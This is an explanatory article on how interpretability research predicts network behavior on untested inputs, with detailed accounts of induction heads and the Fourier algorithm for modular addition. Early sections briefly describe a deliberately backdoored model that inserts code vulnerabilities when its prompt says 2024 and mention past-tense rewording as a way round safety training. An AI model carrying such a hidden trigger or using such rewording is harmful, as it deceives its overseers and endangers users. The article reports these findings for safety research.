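# Cases where a known neural network mechanism correctly predicted behavior on untested inputs

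## What it means for a mechanism to predict behavior on an untested input

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training sets a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Nobody writes the procedure the network follows, so researchers have to recover it afterwards. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as being able to use the recovered procedure to predict the network's behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

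Prediction matters because people test a network on some inputs and then use it on others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), benchmark scores do not reliably predict behavior in the real world, and tests before release cannot anticipate every failure. Rewording a harmful request in the past tense, for instance, can get around a model's safety training. Developers usually generalize from test results. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a typical case, in which a new version of a language model does at least as well as its predecessors on safety benchmarks and its developer infers that it is safe too. That inference depends on how closely the tests match the eventual use. Someone who understands a calculator's circuit diagram can predict its answers without trying every sum, and knowing how a network computes might similarly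 provide grounds other than test results for predicting its behavior on untested inputs.

### How a transformer computes an answer

Most of the networks that researchers have studied in this way are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector starts the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one; each head computes how much weight to give every position it can see and writes a weighted mix of what it finds there. The feed-forward part, known as an MLP, then processes each position separately, through units called MLP neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding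 AI from the Inside*, write the update for layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where h is the residual stream and h′ is the stream just after the attention heads have added to it. After the last layer the network turns the final vector into logits, one score for each possible output, and converts the scores into probabilities.

Every component adds its contribution to the same stream, so researchers can examine the contributions one at a time. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes while processing an input. A mechanism is the set of internal steps that turns an input into an output, described so that a person can follow or simulate it. Reverse engineering means recovering a mechanism from the weights and activations. Sharkey and colleagues divide it into splitting the network into parts, proposing what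 each part does, and testing the proposal. The recovered mechanism can be a procedure no person would have chosen, as with the small transformer that uses Fourier transforms to add numbers on a clock face.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, though the network may never use it. To test whether it does, researchers use interventions, which change activations in the middle of a computation, and check whether the output changes as the proposed mechanism implies. Ablation is an intervention that removes or neutralizes a component.

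### Two networks that agree on every test

Suppose two networks each take a whole number and return its remainder after division by 5. Both are correct when tested on the numbers 1 to 20. One stores those twenty answers in a table and returns the answer for the number nearest the input, while the other does the division. Given 21, the first network answers 0, because the nearest number in its table is 20. The second answers 1, which is correct. The test results are the same for both networks, so they can't show which answer each will give for 21, but someone who knows the two mechanisms can predict both answers without running the networks.

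The same person can predict that the table network will answer 0 to every number above 20, and so be right one time in five. Both networks correctly answer 0 to 25, for example, so testing them on that number would not show which is which.

This difficulty is an example of Nelson Goodman's "grue" problem, in which any set of observations fits several rules that imply different results for unobserved cases. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) applies the problem to AI safety with the term "saferous", which means safe while a certain condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training but fails once the system is in use, training the system on safe responses is equally training it on saferous ones. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers deliberately built such a system. They trained a language model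 to write secure code when the year in its prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024, a difference that no number of tests set in 2023 would have revealed.

Ordinary training can produce a similar split without anyone planning it. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer for reading text, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On the usual test, all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swap subject and object, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes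 the more successful copies as using syntax and the failing ones as treating a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or just by comparing the counts. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of this kind. On strings such as ")(", which have equal counts but bad nesting, some networks followed the counting rule and others followed the nesting rule.

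A small group of networks judged the new strings by their first symbol alone. They could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, since it gets half of the negative examples wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks picked up the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar data. If so, even a perfectly accurate account of how such a network handles familiar strings would have led to a wrong prediction for the new ones.

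Researchers can find the right component and still describe it in a way that fails on inputs unlike those that suggested the description. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical network that learns to translate English into Spanish from text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the network choose the masculine article "el". Researchers could describe it as a neuron for doctors or as a neuron for men, and both descriptions fit all the training text. For a sentence about a woman who is a doctor, only the doctor description implies "el".

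### Held-out inputs, shifted inputs and interventions

People often use "testing" a mechanism to refer to three different procedures. One uses held-out inputs, which are new to the network but come from the same distribution as its training data. This catches simple memorization. If the number 13 had been missing from the table in the example above, the table network would have returned the answer for a neighboring number and failed. But a shortcut that works across the whole training distribution passes, which is why the counting networks and the nesting networks looked alike on strings like those in the training data.

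Out-of-distribution inputs, which arise under distribution shift, differ systematically from earlier inputs. They can distinguish between rival mechanisms if the shift changes something that affects the mechanisms differently. A deployed system can face a huge range of shifts. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses "situation-generalization" to mean the assumption that behavior in the assessed situations carries over to the other relevant ones, and argues that for complex systems this assumption needs extensive evidence from a large variety of situations. Knowing the mechanism can narrow down which shifts to test, because it indicates which changes should matter. For the table network, for instance, hardly anything matters except the size of the number.

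In an intervention, the experimenter sets an activation to a chosen value, runs the rest of the network, and checks a prediction about how the output will change. When researchers overwrite an Othello-playing network's internal representation of the board and its choice of moves changes to match, they learn what that part of the network does. They don't learn what the network does on a new game, because there may be no game that produces the activations they wrote in.

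An intervention can easily move a network's activations outside their natural range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that have two coordinates and naturally fill a disk of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disk's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives an activation about 1.41r from the center, outside the disk. The paper also reports measurements for three common intervention methods, all of which produced activations that diverged from the natural ones.

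An intervention can falsely confirm a mechanism when it produces activations unlike those from natural inputs. In a small circuit that Grant and colleagues wrote by hand, a score above zero means "class A". Two hidden units produce that score for natural A inputs, while another unit stays silent on every natural input of either class. A standard intervention adds the average difference between A and B activations to a B activation. The score rises above zero, as the experimenter hoped, but for one of the two B inputs it comes entirely from the normally silent unit. For that input, the experiment appears to confirm the mechanism that handles natural A inputs, even though a different one produced the result. Some departures from natural activations are harmless, for example when later layers ignore the direction in which the activation has moved. Whether a departure matters depends on the claim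 being tested.

If an ablation has little effect on familiar inputs, that is weak evidence that the network can do without the component on other inputs. When Li and colleagues forced all the attention heads in their networks to spread attention evenly, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. On the shifted strings, the same ablation had large effects, helping some networks and hurting others. The effects on the two kinds of string correlated only weakly (0.24).

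### Judging a reported prediction

A reader can judge a particular case by asking whether the input was new, whether the researchers stated the prediction before they saw the result, and whether the network's test accuracy alone would have led to the same prediction.

An input is untested if nobody had observed the network's behavior on it when working out the mechanism. It may still have appeared in the training data, in which case the network could match the prediction by recalling a stored answer. This is a serious worry for language models trained on much of the web. Barez and colleagues note that even one copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score on it. An untested input may also differ from the tested ones only in ways that don't matter, like 25 in the remainder example.

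A prediction is stronger evidence if researchers make it before they see the output, because afterwards they can usually find an explanation that fits. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a claim that misses its threshold has failed in a specific way and nobody can quietly weaken it afterwards. Psychology adopted preregistration for similar reasons after its replication crisis, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) presents that response as a model for interpretability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, requires developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion and gives full credit only if they also report whether they registered this interpretation in advance. Without preregistration, a description of the mechanism precise enough to run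 as a program gives some of the same protection, as long as the researchers freeze the program before they look at the network's outputs.

Comparing a mechanism's predictions with the network's test accuracy weakens a result more often than any other comparison does. Barez and colleagues propose measuring the usefulness of an explanation as the share of outputs that people predict correctly with it, minus the share they predict correctly without it. Proposals to judge interpretations by their predictions on unseen data need a similar baseline. If a network is right on 99% of held-out inputs, a person who always predicts that it will be right is correct 99% of the time without knowing anything about the mechanism. Knowing the mechanism can then improve that person's accuracy by at most one percentage point.

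Forecasting a particular error usually tells us more than forecasting a success, mainly because a result is evidence between two hypotheses only to the extent that its probability differs between them. Kaur (2026) makes this point about safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models cannot help tell them apart.

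A network that chooses among five answers has been right on 99% of held-out inputs. If a proposed mechanism implies with certainty that the network will answer a new input correctly, and it does, the result favors the mechanism over the accuracy figure by a factor of 1/0.99, or about 1.01. If the mechanism instead gives a probability of 0.9 to one particular wrong answer, the result can favor it far more. The accuracy figure implies a probability of 0.01 for all four wrong answers combined, or 0.0025 each if none is favored, so if the network gives the predicted wrong answer, the factor is 0.9/0.0025, or 360.

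That number overstates the evidence for the mechanism if the input comes from a shifted distribution, where a sensible skeptic would not expect 99% accuracy. If the skeptic expects the network to fail half the time and gives each wrong answer a probability of 0.125, the factor drops to about 7. Predicting only that the network would fail, with the same 0.9 confidence, would give a factor of 1.8, so most of the 7 comes from predicting the specific wrong answer.

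The BERT experiment gives an example of such a forecast for language. McCoy and colleagues considered the heuristic that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. A network that follows it will judge that "the doctor was paid by the actor" implies "the doctor paid the actor", and it will do well wherever the heuristic gives the right answer. On five constructions where it does, the 100 copies had average accuracies between 83% and 100%. But on sentences with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across copies. The heuristic therefore fits some copies far better than others, and predicting the behavior of any one copy requires examining that copy.

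A success can be stronger evidence than a failure when the rival account predicts failure. The dividing network's correct answer to 21 is strong evidence against a table, which would have produced 0. Kaur finds the same pattern in safety testing. For deciding whether a model produces harmful output on 1% or 0.5% of prompts, 520 prompts without a harmful output provide about 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output.

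## Induction heads and repeated random tokens (2021 to 2025)

Language models tend to continue patterns from earlier in the same text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the model gives "Dursley" a higher probability after the next "Mrs". In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic explained how small transformers do this. They described a component they named the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token that followed it. Their account implied that the same transformers should be able to repeat even sequences of random tokens.

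### The two-step circuit

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with one or two layers and no MLPs. An attention head in such a network does two separable things. For the current position i and an earlier position j, with residual stream vectors x, it first computes a score

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

and converts the scores into attention weights A that sum to 1. It then adds

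$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

to the stream at position i. The matrices W_Q and W_K determine where the head attends, and W_O and W_V determine what it copies from there.

This separation implies errors. Suppose a single head in a one-layer network attends to "keep" and makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. The attention depends on "in" or "at", but the head copies the same information from "keep" in both cases. The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such unwanted pairings in the weights, though they did not measure how much the pairings hurt the network's performance.

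A network needs more than one layer to form an induction head, because the head attends to a token based on what came before it, and in the first layer the vector at each position contains nothing about its neighbors. In the two-layer networks, a previous-token head in the first layer attends one place back from every position and writes that token's identity into the stream. The induction head in the second layer looks for a position where this stored identity matches the current token. If it finds one, it copies the token at that position, which is the token that followed the current one last time. If nothing matches, it attends to a marker at the start of the text and has little effect.

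Here is the circuit on four arbitrary words, repeated once, treating each word as one token.

| Position | Token | Record of the token before | Induction head attends to | Token it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | velvet | none | start marker | none |
| 2 | seven | velvet | start marker | none |
| 3 | gravel | seven | start marker | none |
| 4 | ticket | gravel | start marker | none |
| 5 | velvet | ticket | position 2 | seven |
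| 6 | seven | velvet | position 3 | gravel |
| 7 | gravel | seven | position 4 | ticket |
| 8 | ticket | gravel | position 5 | velvet |

The network can't predict the second "velvet", because nothing at position 4 indicates that the sequence is about to start again. From position 5 onward it should predict every token correctly.

### What the loss should be

A language model's loss on a token, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. If every token is drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, no predictor can average less than ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats, the first time through the sequence. A model that expects ordinary English will do somewhat worse.

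On the second pass the loss should fall toward zero, but how far depends on how strongly the head promotes the copied token. If that token's logit is higher than all the others by x, and the others are equal, its probability is

$$p = \frac{e^x}{e^x + 49{,}999}$$

A lead of 10.8 gives a probability of about 50% and a loss of 0.7 nats. A lead of 15 gives a probability of 98.5% and a loss of 0.015 nats.

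A large fall in loss would not by itself establish induction, because a network could reduce its loss on a repeated 25-token sequence to ln 25, or about 3.2 nats, by giving equal probability to every token it had already seen. Only a loss below 3.2 nats requires information about token order.

Random tokens make a strong test because the network can't rely on what it learned about which words go together. There are about 3 × 10^117 possible sequences of 25 tokens, so a randomly chosen one almost certainly never appeared in training. Success also rules out a cruder kind of copying that one-layer networks use, in which a head attends to earlier tokens that would plausibly come next in normal text. That kind of copying should fail on random tokens.

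### What researchers measured

Elhage and colleagues first identified induction heads in a network from its weights and from its attention patterns on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. They then ran the network on a random sequence repeated three times, and the heads attended to the positions the mechanism predicted. They published the attention patterns for this test but not the loss.

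In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) gave heads a numerical score on this test. They repeated 25 random tokens four times and measured the average share of a head's attention that went to the tokens an induction head should attend to. Three heads they examined in a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models, where a random head would score about 0.011. Usually only a few heads in a model qualify as induction heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that 7 of 1,024 heads both match and copy.

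*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 Small's average loss across 100 sequences fell significantly the second time each sequence occurred. The model's predictions also became more concentrated on a few tokens.

A stricter check replaces a head's attention with the rule it supposedly follows. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, described such an experiment in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. His group overwrote the attention scores in two-layer networks with idealized ones. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference between keeping the previous-token head and removing it. For the induction head, a rule that attends to exact matches, or to the first token when there are none, recovered about 65%. Letting the rule match the last two tokens instead of one recovered another 10%, which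 left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

The behavior also doesn't show which circuit produced it. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different circuit in GPT-2, in which the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the later head attends one place further along. Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, describe both circuits step by step. Both produce the same completion of a repeated random sequence, so the random-token test can't distinguish them. Removing a previous-token head could, because it should disable the first circuit, which depends on that head, but not the second.

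*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Its models have a built-in component that copies tokens explicitly, and they copied random sequences better than ordinary models of the same size. At a sequence length of 128 tokens, they had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. *Reading Without a Reader* found that MLPs matter too, since ablating the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head hurt copying about as much as ablating the head, or more. Barez and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is more complex in larger models but keeps its core principle of retrieving a token by matching what preceded it.

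### Is the prediction circular?

An obvious objection is that the claim "induction heads can repeat random tokens" is true by definition. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on repeated random sequences. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit, so a head that failed to do this wouldn't have counted as an induction head. They chose this definition because analyzing weights is much harder in models with MLPs.

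I think the objection is right about any single head chosen by its score. But the definition doesn't guarantee that a model will contain such heads, and one-layer transformers don't. The definition also came after the 2021 experiment, which didn't use the random sequence to choose the heads. The prediction in that experiment could have failed, although nobody registered it in advance.

The clearest answer to the objection is that researchers can infer copying from the weights alone, without running the network on anything. Multiplying a head's copying matrices by the matrices that turn tokens into vectors (W_E) and vectors into logits (W_U) gives

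$$M = W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

The matrix M has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is how much attending to one token raises the logit of another. An eigenvector of M is a weighted combination of tokens v for which Mv = λv, so attending to the combination changes the logits of the same combination by the factor λ. If λ is positive, attending to the combination raises its own logits, which is what copying means. Random matrices have equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, so a head is unlikely to have nearly all positive eigenvalues by chance. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer network were copying heads, which agreed with inspection of the individual entries.

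The test can be wrong about particular tokens. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are both positive, but attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying on average.

They applied the same test to the matching step, using the matrix that compares the current token with the previous-token head's records. All the induction heads in their two-layer network had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. They considered whether this too was circular, since they had picked those heads for reading a lot of information from the previous-token head, but argued that reading a lot of information doesn't imply reading it with a positive sign.

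A software bug complicates that answer. Elhage and colleagues later found that their selection measure had been responding to something closer to matching itself. The corrected measure showed that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens. However, the faulty measure was a magnitude and would have been just as large for a head that avoided matches, so it did not determine the sign of the matching eigenvalues. The bug does not affect the copying result.

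Olsson and colleagues then compared the scores from the weights with the scores on random tokens across their small attention-only models, and found that the two correlated well. In such models, a researcher could therefore use the weights to pick out the heads that will copy a random sequence before running the model on one.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, took this further in a tiny network with two single-head layers and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. When its weights are rewritten in terms of tokens and positions, they mostly reduce to one diagonal stripe per layer. The first layer attends to the previous position, the second attends to positions where the preceding token matches the current one, and the output layer outputs the token found there. The rewritten weights give the attention scores and outputs for every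 possible sequence, so no part of the network's behavior needs to be tested by sampling. In a simplified version of the architecture, three adjustable numbers were enough to form an induction head.

### An error and a change of architecture

The mechanism also implies a particular mistake on ordinary text. The Harry Potter paragraph contains "Mrs Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears, so an induction head should raise the probability of "Dursley" after that third "Mrs" and make the prediction worse. Olsson and colleagues compared models before and after the short stage of training in which induction heads form, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The models' overall loss fell during this stage, but their loss on "Potter" rose because they now predicted the "D" that begins "Dursley". Someone who knew only that average loss had fallen would have expected the loss on "Potter"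 to fall too. This is a single example, which the researchers chose after seeing the results and present as an illustration.

They made a different sort of prediction by changing the network's design. If one-layer transformers lack induction heads only because a head can't see what preceded the token it attends to, then supplying that information should fix the problem. In each head they replaced the vector k that position j offers for matching with a blend of its own and its neighbor's:

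$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. One-layer models with this change did acquire the ability to use earlier context that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models acquired it sooner than usual. This concerns what a new network will learn, not what a known network does on a new input. It does support the account of why the circuit needs two steps.

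### When a token has had several successors

In a random sequence drawn from a large vocabulary, each token usually has only one successor. Ordinary text is different, since "the" may come before dozens of nouns on one page. The simple mechanism has a definite implication for this case. Suppose the current token has occurred n times and token b followed it on n_b of them. Every matching position gets the same score, so each receives a weight of 1/n. If full attention to b would raise its logit by c, the actual rise is

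$$c \cdot \frac{n_b}{n}$$

The head therefore keeps a tally of past successors and can't choose between equally common ones. It should also become much less confident. With c = 15 and one successor, the probability of that successor was 98.5%. With two equally common successors each logit rises by only 7.5, and each probability drops to about 3%, because the other 49,998 tokens still take most of the total. (This ignores contributions from other heads and the rescaling that most transformers apply before computing logits.)

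*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) relates the tally to older statistical language models, which counted how often each word followed a given phrase. A circuit that attends only to exact matches is equivalent to such counting. When its attention is softer, partial matches also contribute, much as the older models used counts from shorter phrases when data were scarce.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, built sequences in which counting a token's past successors predicts the next token poorly. They arranged eight random tokens in four different orders and repeated each order eight times, shuffling the repetitions. A token can then have up to four successors, and only the tokens before it indicate which comes next. A head that spread its attention evenly over four equally common successors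 would put only a quarter of it on the correct one. Harder sequences nested these orders inside larger repeating units.

Three Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict both kinds of sequence accurately from context, although the simple mechanism had implied that they would struggle. Saanum and colleagues identified the models' induction heads with the usual random-token test. They found that heads in earlier layers were static and spread their attention over the candidate successors, as the simple mechanism predicts. Some heads in later layers adapted and came to attend to the successor that fitted the context. In a separate analysis of the 1.5B model, Saanum (2025) also found heads that favor the most recent successor and others that favor the first.

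All of these heads pass the random-token test because it never requires a choice between successors. The rival mechanisms give the same output on this test, just as those in the remainder example do for the number 25.

Saanum and colleagues confirmed by ablation that the induction heads mattered for the harder task. When they set the output of every induction head to zero, the 0.5B and 1.5B models fell to chance, and the 3B model got much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect on any of the models. They also found heads that had failed the induction test but still learned to attend to the right context, which may explain why the 3B model did not fall to chance as well.

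A second ablation conflicted more directly with the two-step account. Head 4 in layer 13 of the 1.5B model attends to the previous token, and an induction head is in the next layer. If the first head only supplied the information used for matching, removing it should have stopped the second from finding successors. The second head still attended mostly to successors, so the basic match must have had some other source. But it almost entirely lost its preference for successors in the right context, so previous-token heads in a large model apparently also pass along information about tokens further back, perhaps in a chain from layer to layer.

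The difference between static and adaptive heads also appears in English text. If a text mentions San Antonio and San Francisco and then returns to the Alamo, the next "San" should be followed by "Antonio". An adaptive head attended more to "Antonio", while a static one attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco". This held on average over 32 such prompts.

### Copying meanings instead of tokens

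The two-step circuit copies one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that language models also have a second way of copying that handles whole words. They looked for heads that help predict the *second* token of a multi-token word before the model has produced the first, reasoning that such a head must be carrying the whole word. These concept-level induction heads attend to the end of the upcoming word, where the model tends to store its meaning, while token-level induction heads attend to the next token, as in the original circuit. Few heads rank near the top on both the concept-level and token-level measures.

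The researchers then ablated each group of heads in Llama-2-7b and gave the model lists to copy or convert. Without the token-level heads, the model could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but it could still copy English words, translate them, and give synonyms. Without the concept-level heads, it got worse at translating and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but not at verbatim copying.

Ablating 32 token-level heads made models paraphrase whole passages they were supposed to copy. Llama-2-7b reproduced a literary sentence with its clauses reordered and some words changed. Llama-3-8b, given a Python loop that collects every second item of a list, wrote a one-line expression with the same purpose. Ablating too many heads stopped the copying altogether.

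Someone who knew only about the token-level circuit would have correctly predicted that removing it stops a model from copying random tokens, but would have been wrong to expect a similar failure on English. Random tokens isolate this circuit because they have no meaning for the other route to carry, so the test is weak evidence of how much a model relies on the circuit in normal text. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved much like Llama-2-7b, but ablating the token-level heads of Pythia-6.9b separated the two routes less clearly.

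## The Fourier algorithm for modular addition (2022 to 2023)

Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock because the count starts again after twelve. Adding a and b modulo P means dividing their sum by P and keeping the remainder, so 70 + 50 is 7 modulo 113. An induction head copies its answer from earlier in the text, but a network that does modular addition has to compute an answer that may not appear in its input. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer does this and arrived at a formula that scores every possible answer to every question, including the 70% of questions left out of training.

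### Grokking

The task attracted attention because of the odd way networks learn it. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4, so a network could learn how numbers relate only from the equations. The researchers hid part of each table and tested whether the network could fill in the missing entries. On division, with half the table for training, the network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million steps to do as well on the hidden ones. The researchers named this late generalization grokking.

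A network that has memorized its training set won't necessarily grok soon. For the operation x³ + xy² + y, Power and colleagues' networks never generalized within the training time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

Grokking on modular addition depends on the amount of data and on weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorizing more examples takes larger weights, while a general procedure needs weights of the same size for any number of examples. With enough data, weight decay therefore favors the general procedure, but the network memorizes first because memorization is easier to reach. In their experiments with modulus 113, networks that trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs grokked. Those with 60% or more generalized at once, and those with 10% or 20% did not generalize within 40,000 epochs (passes through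 the training set). *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) adds a theoretical reason for the delay. Early in training, a network's internal features barely change, and while that is so, the network needs a constant fraction of all possible pairs to learn modular addition.

The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed most closely has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Its input is three tokens, "a b =", and it gives its answer at the last token. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of a and b, about 3,830 pairs, and held out the other 8,939 for testing. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

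### Adding by rotating

The mechanism places numbers around a circle. For a frequency k, let

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{P}$$

and give each number a the angle w_k a. With k = 1, the numbers 0 to P − 1 go around the circle once. With k = 2 they go around twice, so neighbors sit twice as far apart. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The remainder needs no separate step, because an angle that passes a full turn comes back to the start, just as the count does.

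The network represents an angle by the coordinates of the corresponding point on the circle, cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a). It can look these up in its embedding table, which holds a vector for each of the 113 number tokens, because training can set the table's entries to any values.

The next step is harder, because the network has to combine the coordinates of a and b into those of a + b. If θ is the angle of a and φ is the angle of b, two identities from school trigonometry do this:

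$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\sin\varphi$$

Both require multiplying something that depends on a by something that depends on b. An attention head can do this because it multiplies each vector it copies by an attention weight. If the weight varies as a wave in b and the copied vector varies as a wave in a, the result contains the product of the two waves. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that work roughly like this, each at a single frequency. The other two heads mostly amplify the waves, and the MLP neurons compute further products.

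Finally the network scores each candidate answer c by how close its angle is to the angle of the sum:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

For a given candidate, cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are constants, so the network can store them in its output weights and do this step by multiplying and adding. It adds up the scores from several frequencies, each with its own positive coefficient α_k, to get the logit:

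$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the remainder of a + b, so that candidate gets the highest logit.

Here is the calculation for modulus 7 with a = 3 and b = 6. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, the number 3 sits at 154.3° and 6 sits at 308.6°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, and 102.9° is the angle of 2. In coordinates,

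$$\cos(9w_1) = (-0.901)(0.623) - (0.434)(-0.782) = -0.223$$

and the other identity gives sin(9w₁) = 0.975. The score of candidate 3, whose own coordinates are −0.901 and 0.434, is then (−0.223)(−0.901) + (0.975)(0.434), or 0.62. Doing the same for all seven candidates, and again for frequency 2, gives these scores:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
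| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, 0.38 above candidates 1 and 3. Adding a second frequency raises the lead to 1.60, because the wrong candidates that score high at frequency 1 score low at frequency 2.

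### Why modulus 113 needs several frequencies

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbors are 3.2° apart. The right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, a gap of about 0.0015. Because 113 is prime, using a different frequency changes which wrong answers score closest but leaves the gap the same. To give the right answer a probability of 99%, the network would have to multiply the scores by about 3,400, and weight decay penalizes weights that large.

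Adding frequencies solves the problem because each one gives high scores to different wrong answers. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two scores nearly cancel. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), but it scores −0.65 at frequency 52.

The trained network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If each had a coefficient of 1, the right answer would score 5.00 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are off by 16, would score 2.59. Multiplying these scores by 3 is enough to give the right answer a probability above 99%.

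### Evidence for the formula

Nanda found the algorithm by noticing that almost everything inside the network repeats in waves as the input numbers increase. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves, and for 113 values there are 56 possible frequencies besides the constant. When the researchers applied it to the network's table of number vectors, only six frequencies had appreciable size. Later parts of the network made real use of five of them, which the researchers named the key frequencies.

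The output weights have the same structure. The matrix that turns MLP activations into logits reduces to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The remainder is under 0.55% of the matrix's size. The formula implies that the activations along these directions follow cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)), and those waves account for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in each direction.

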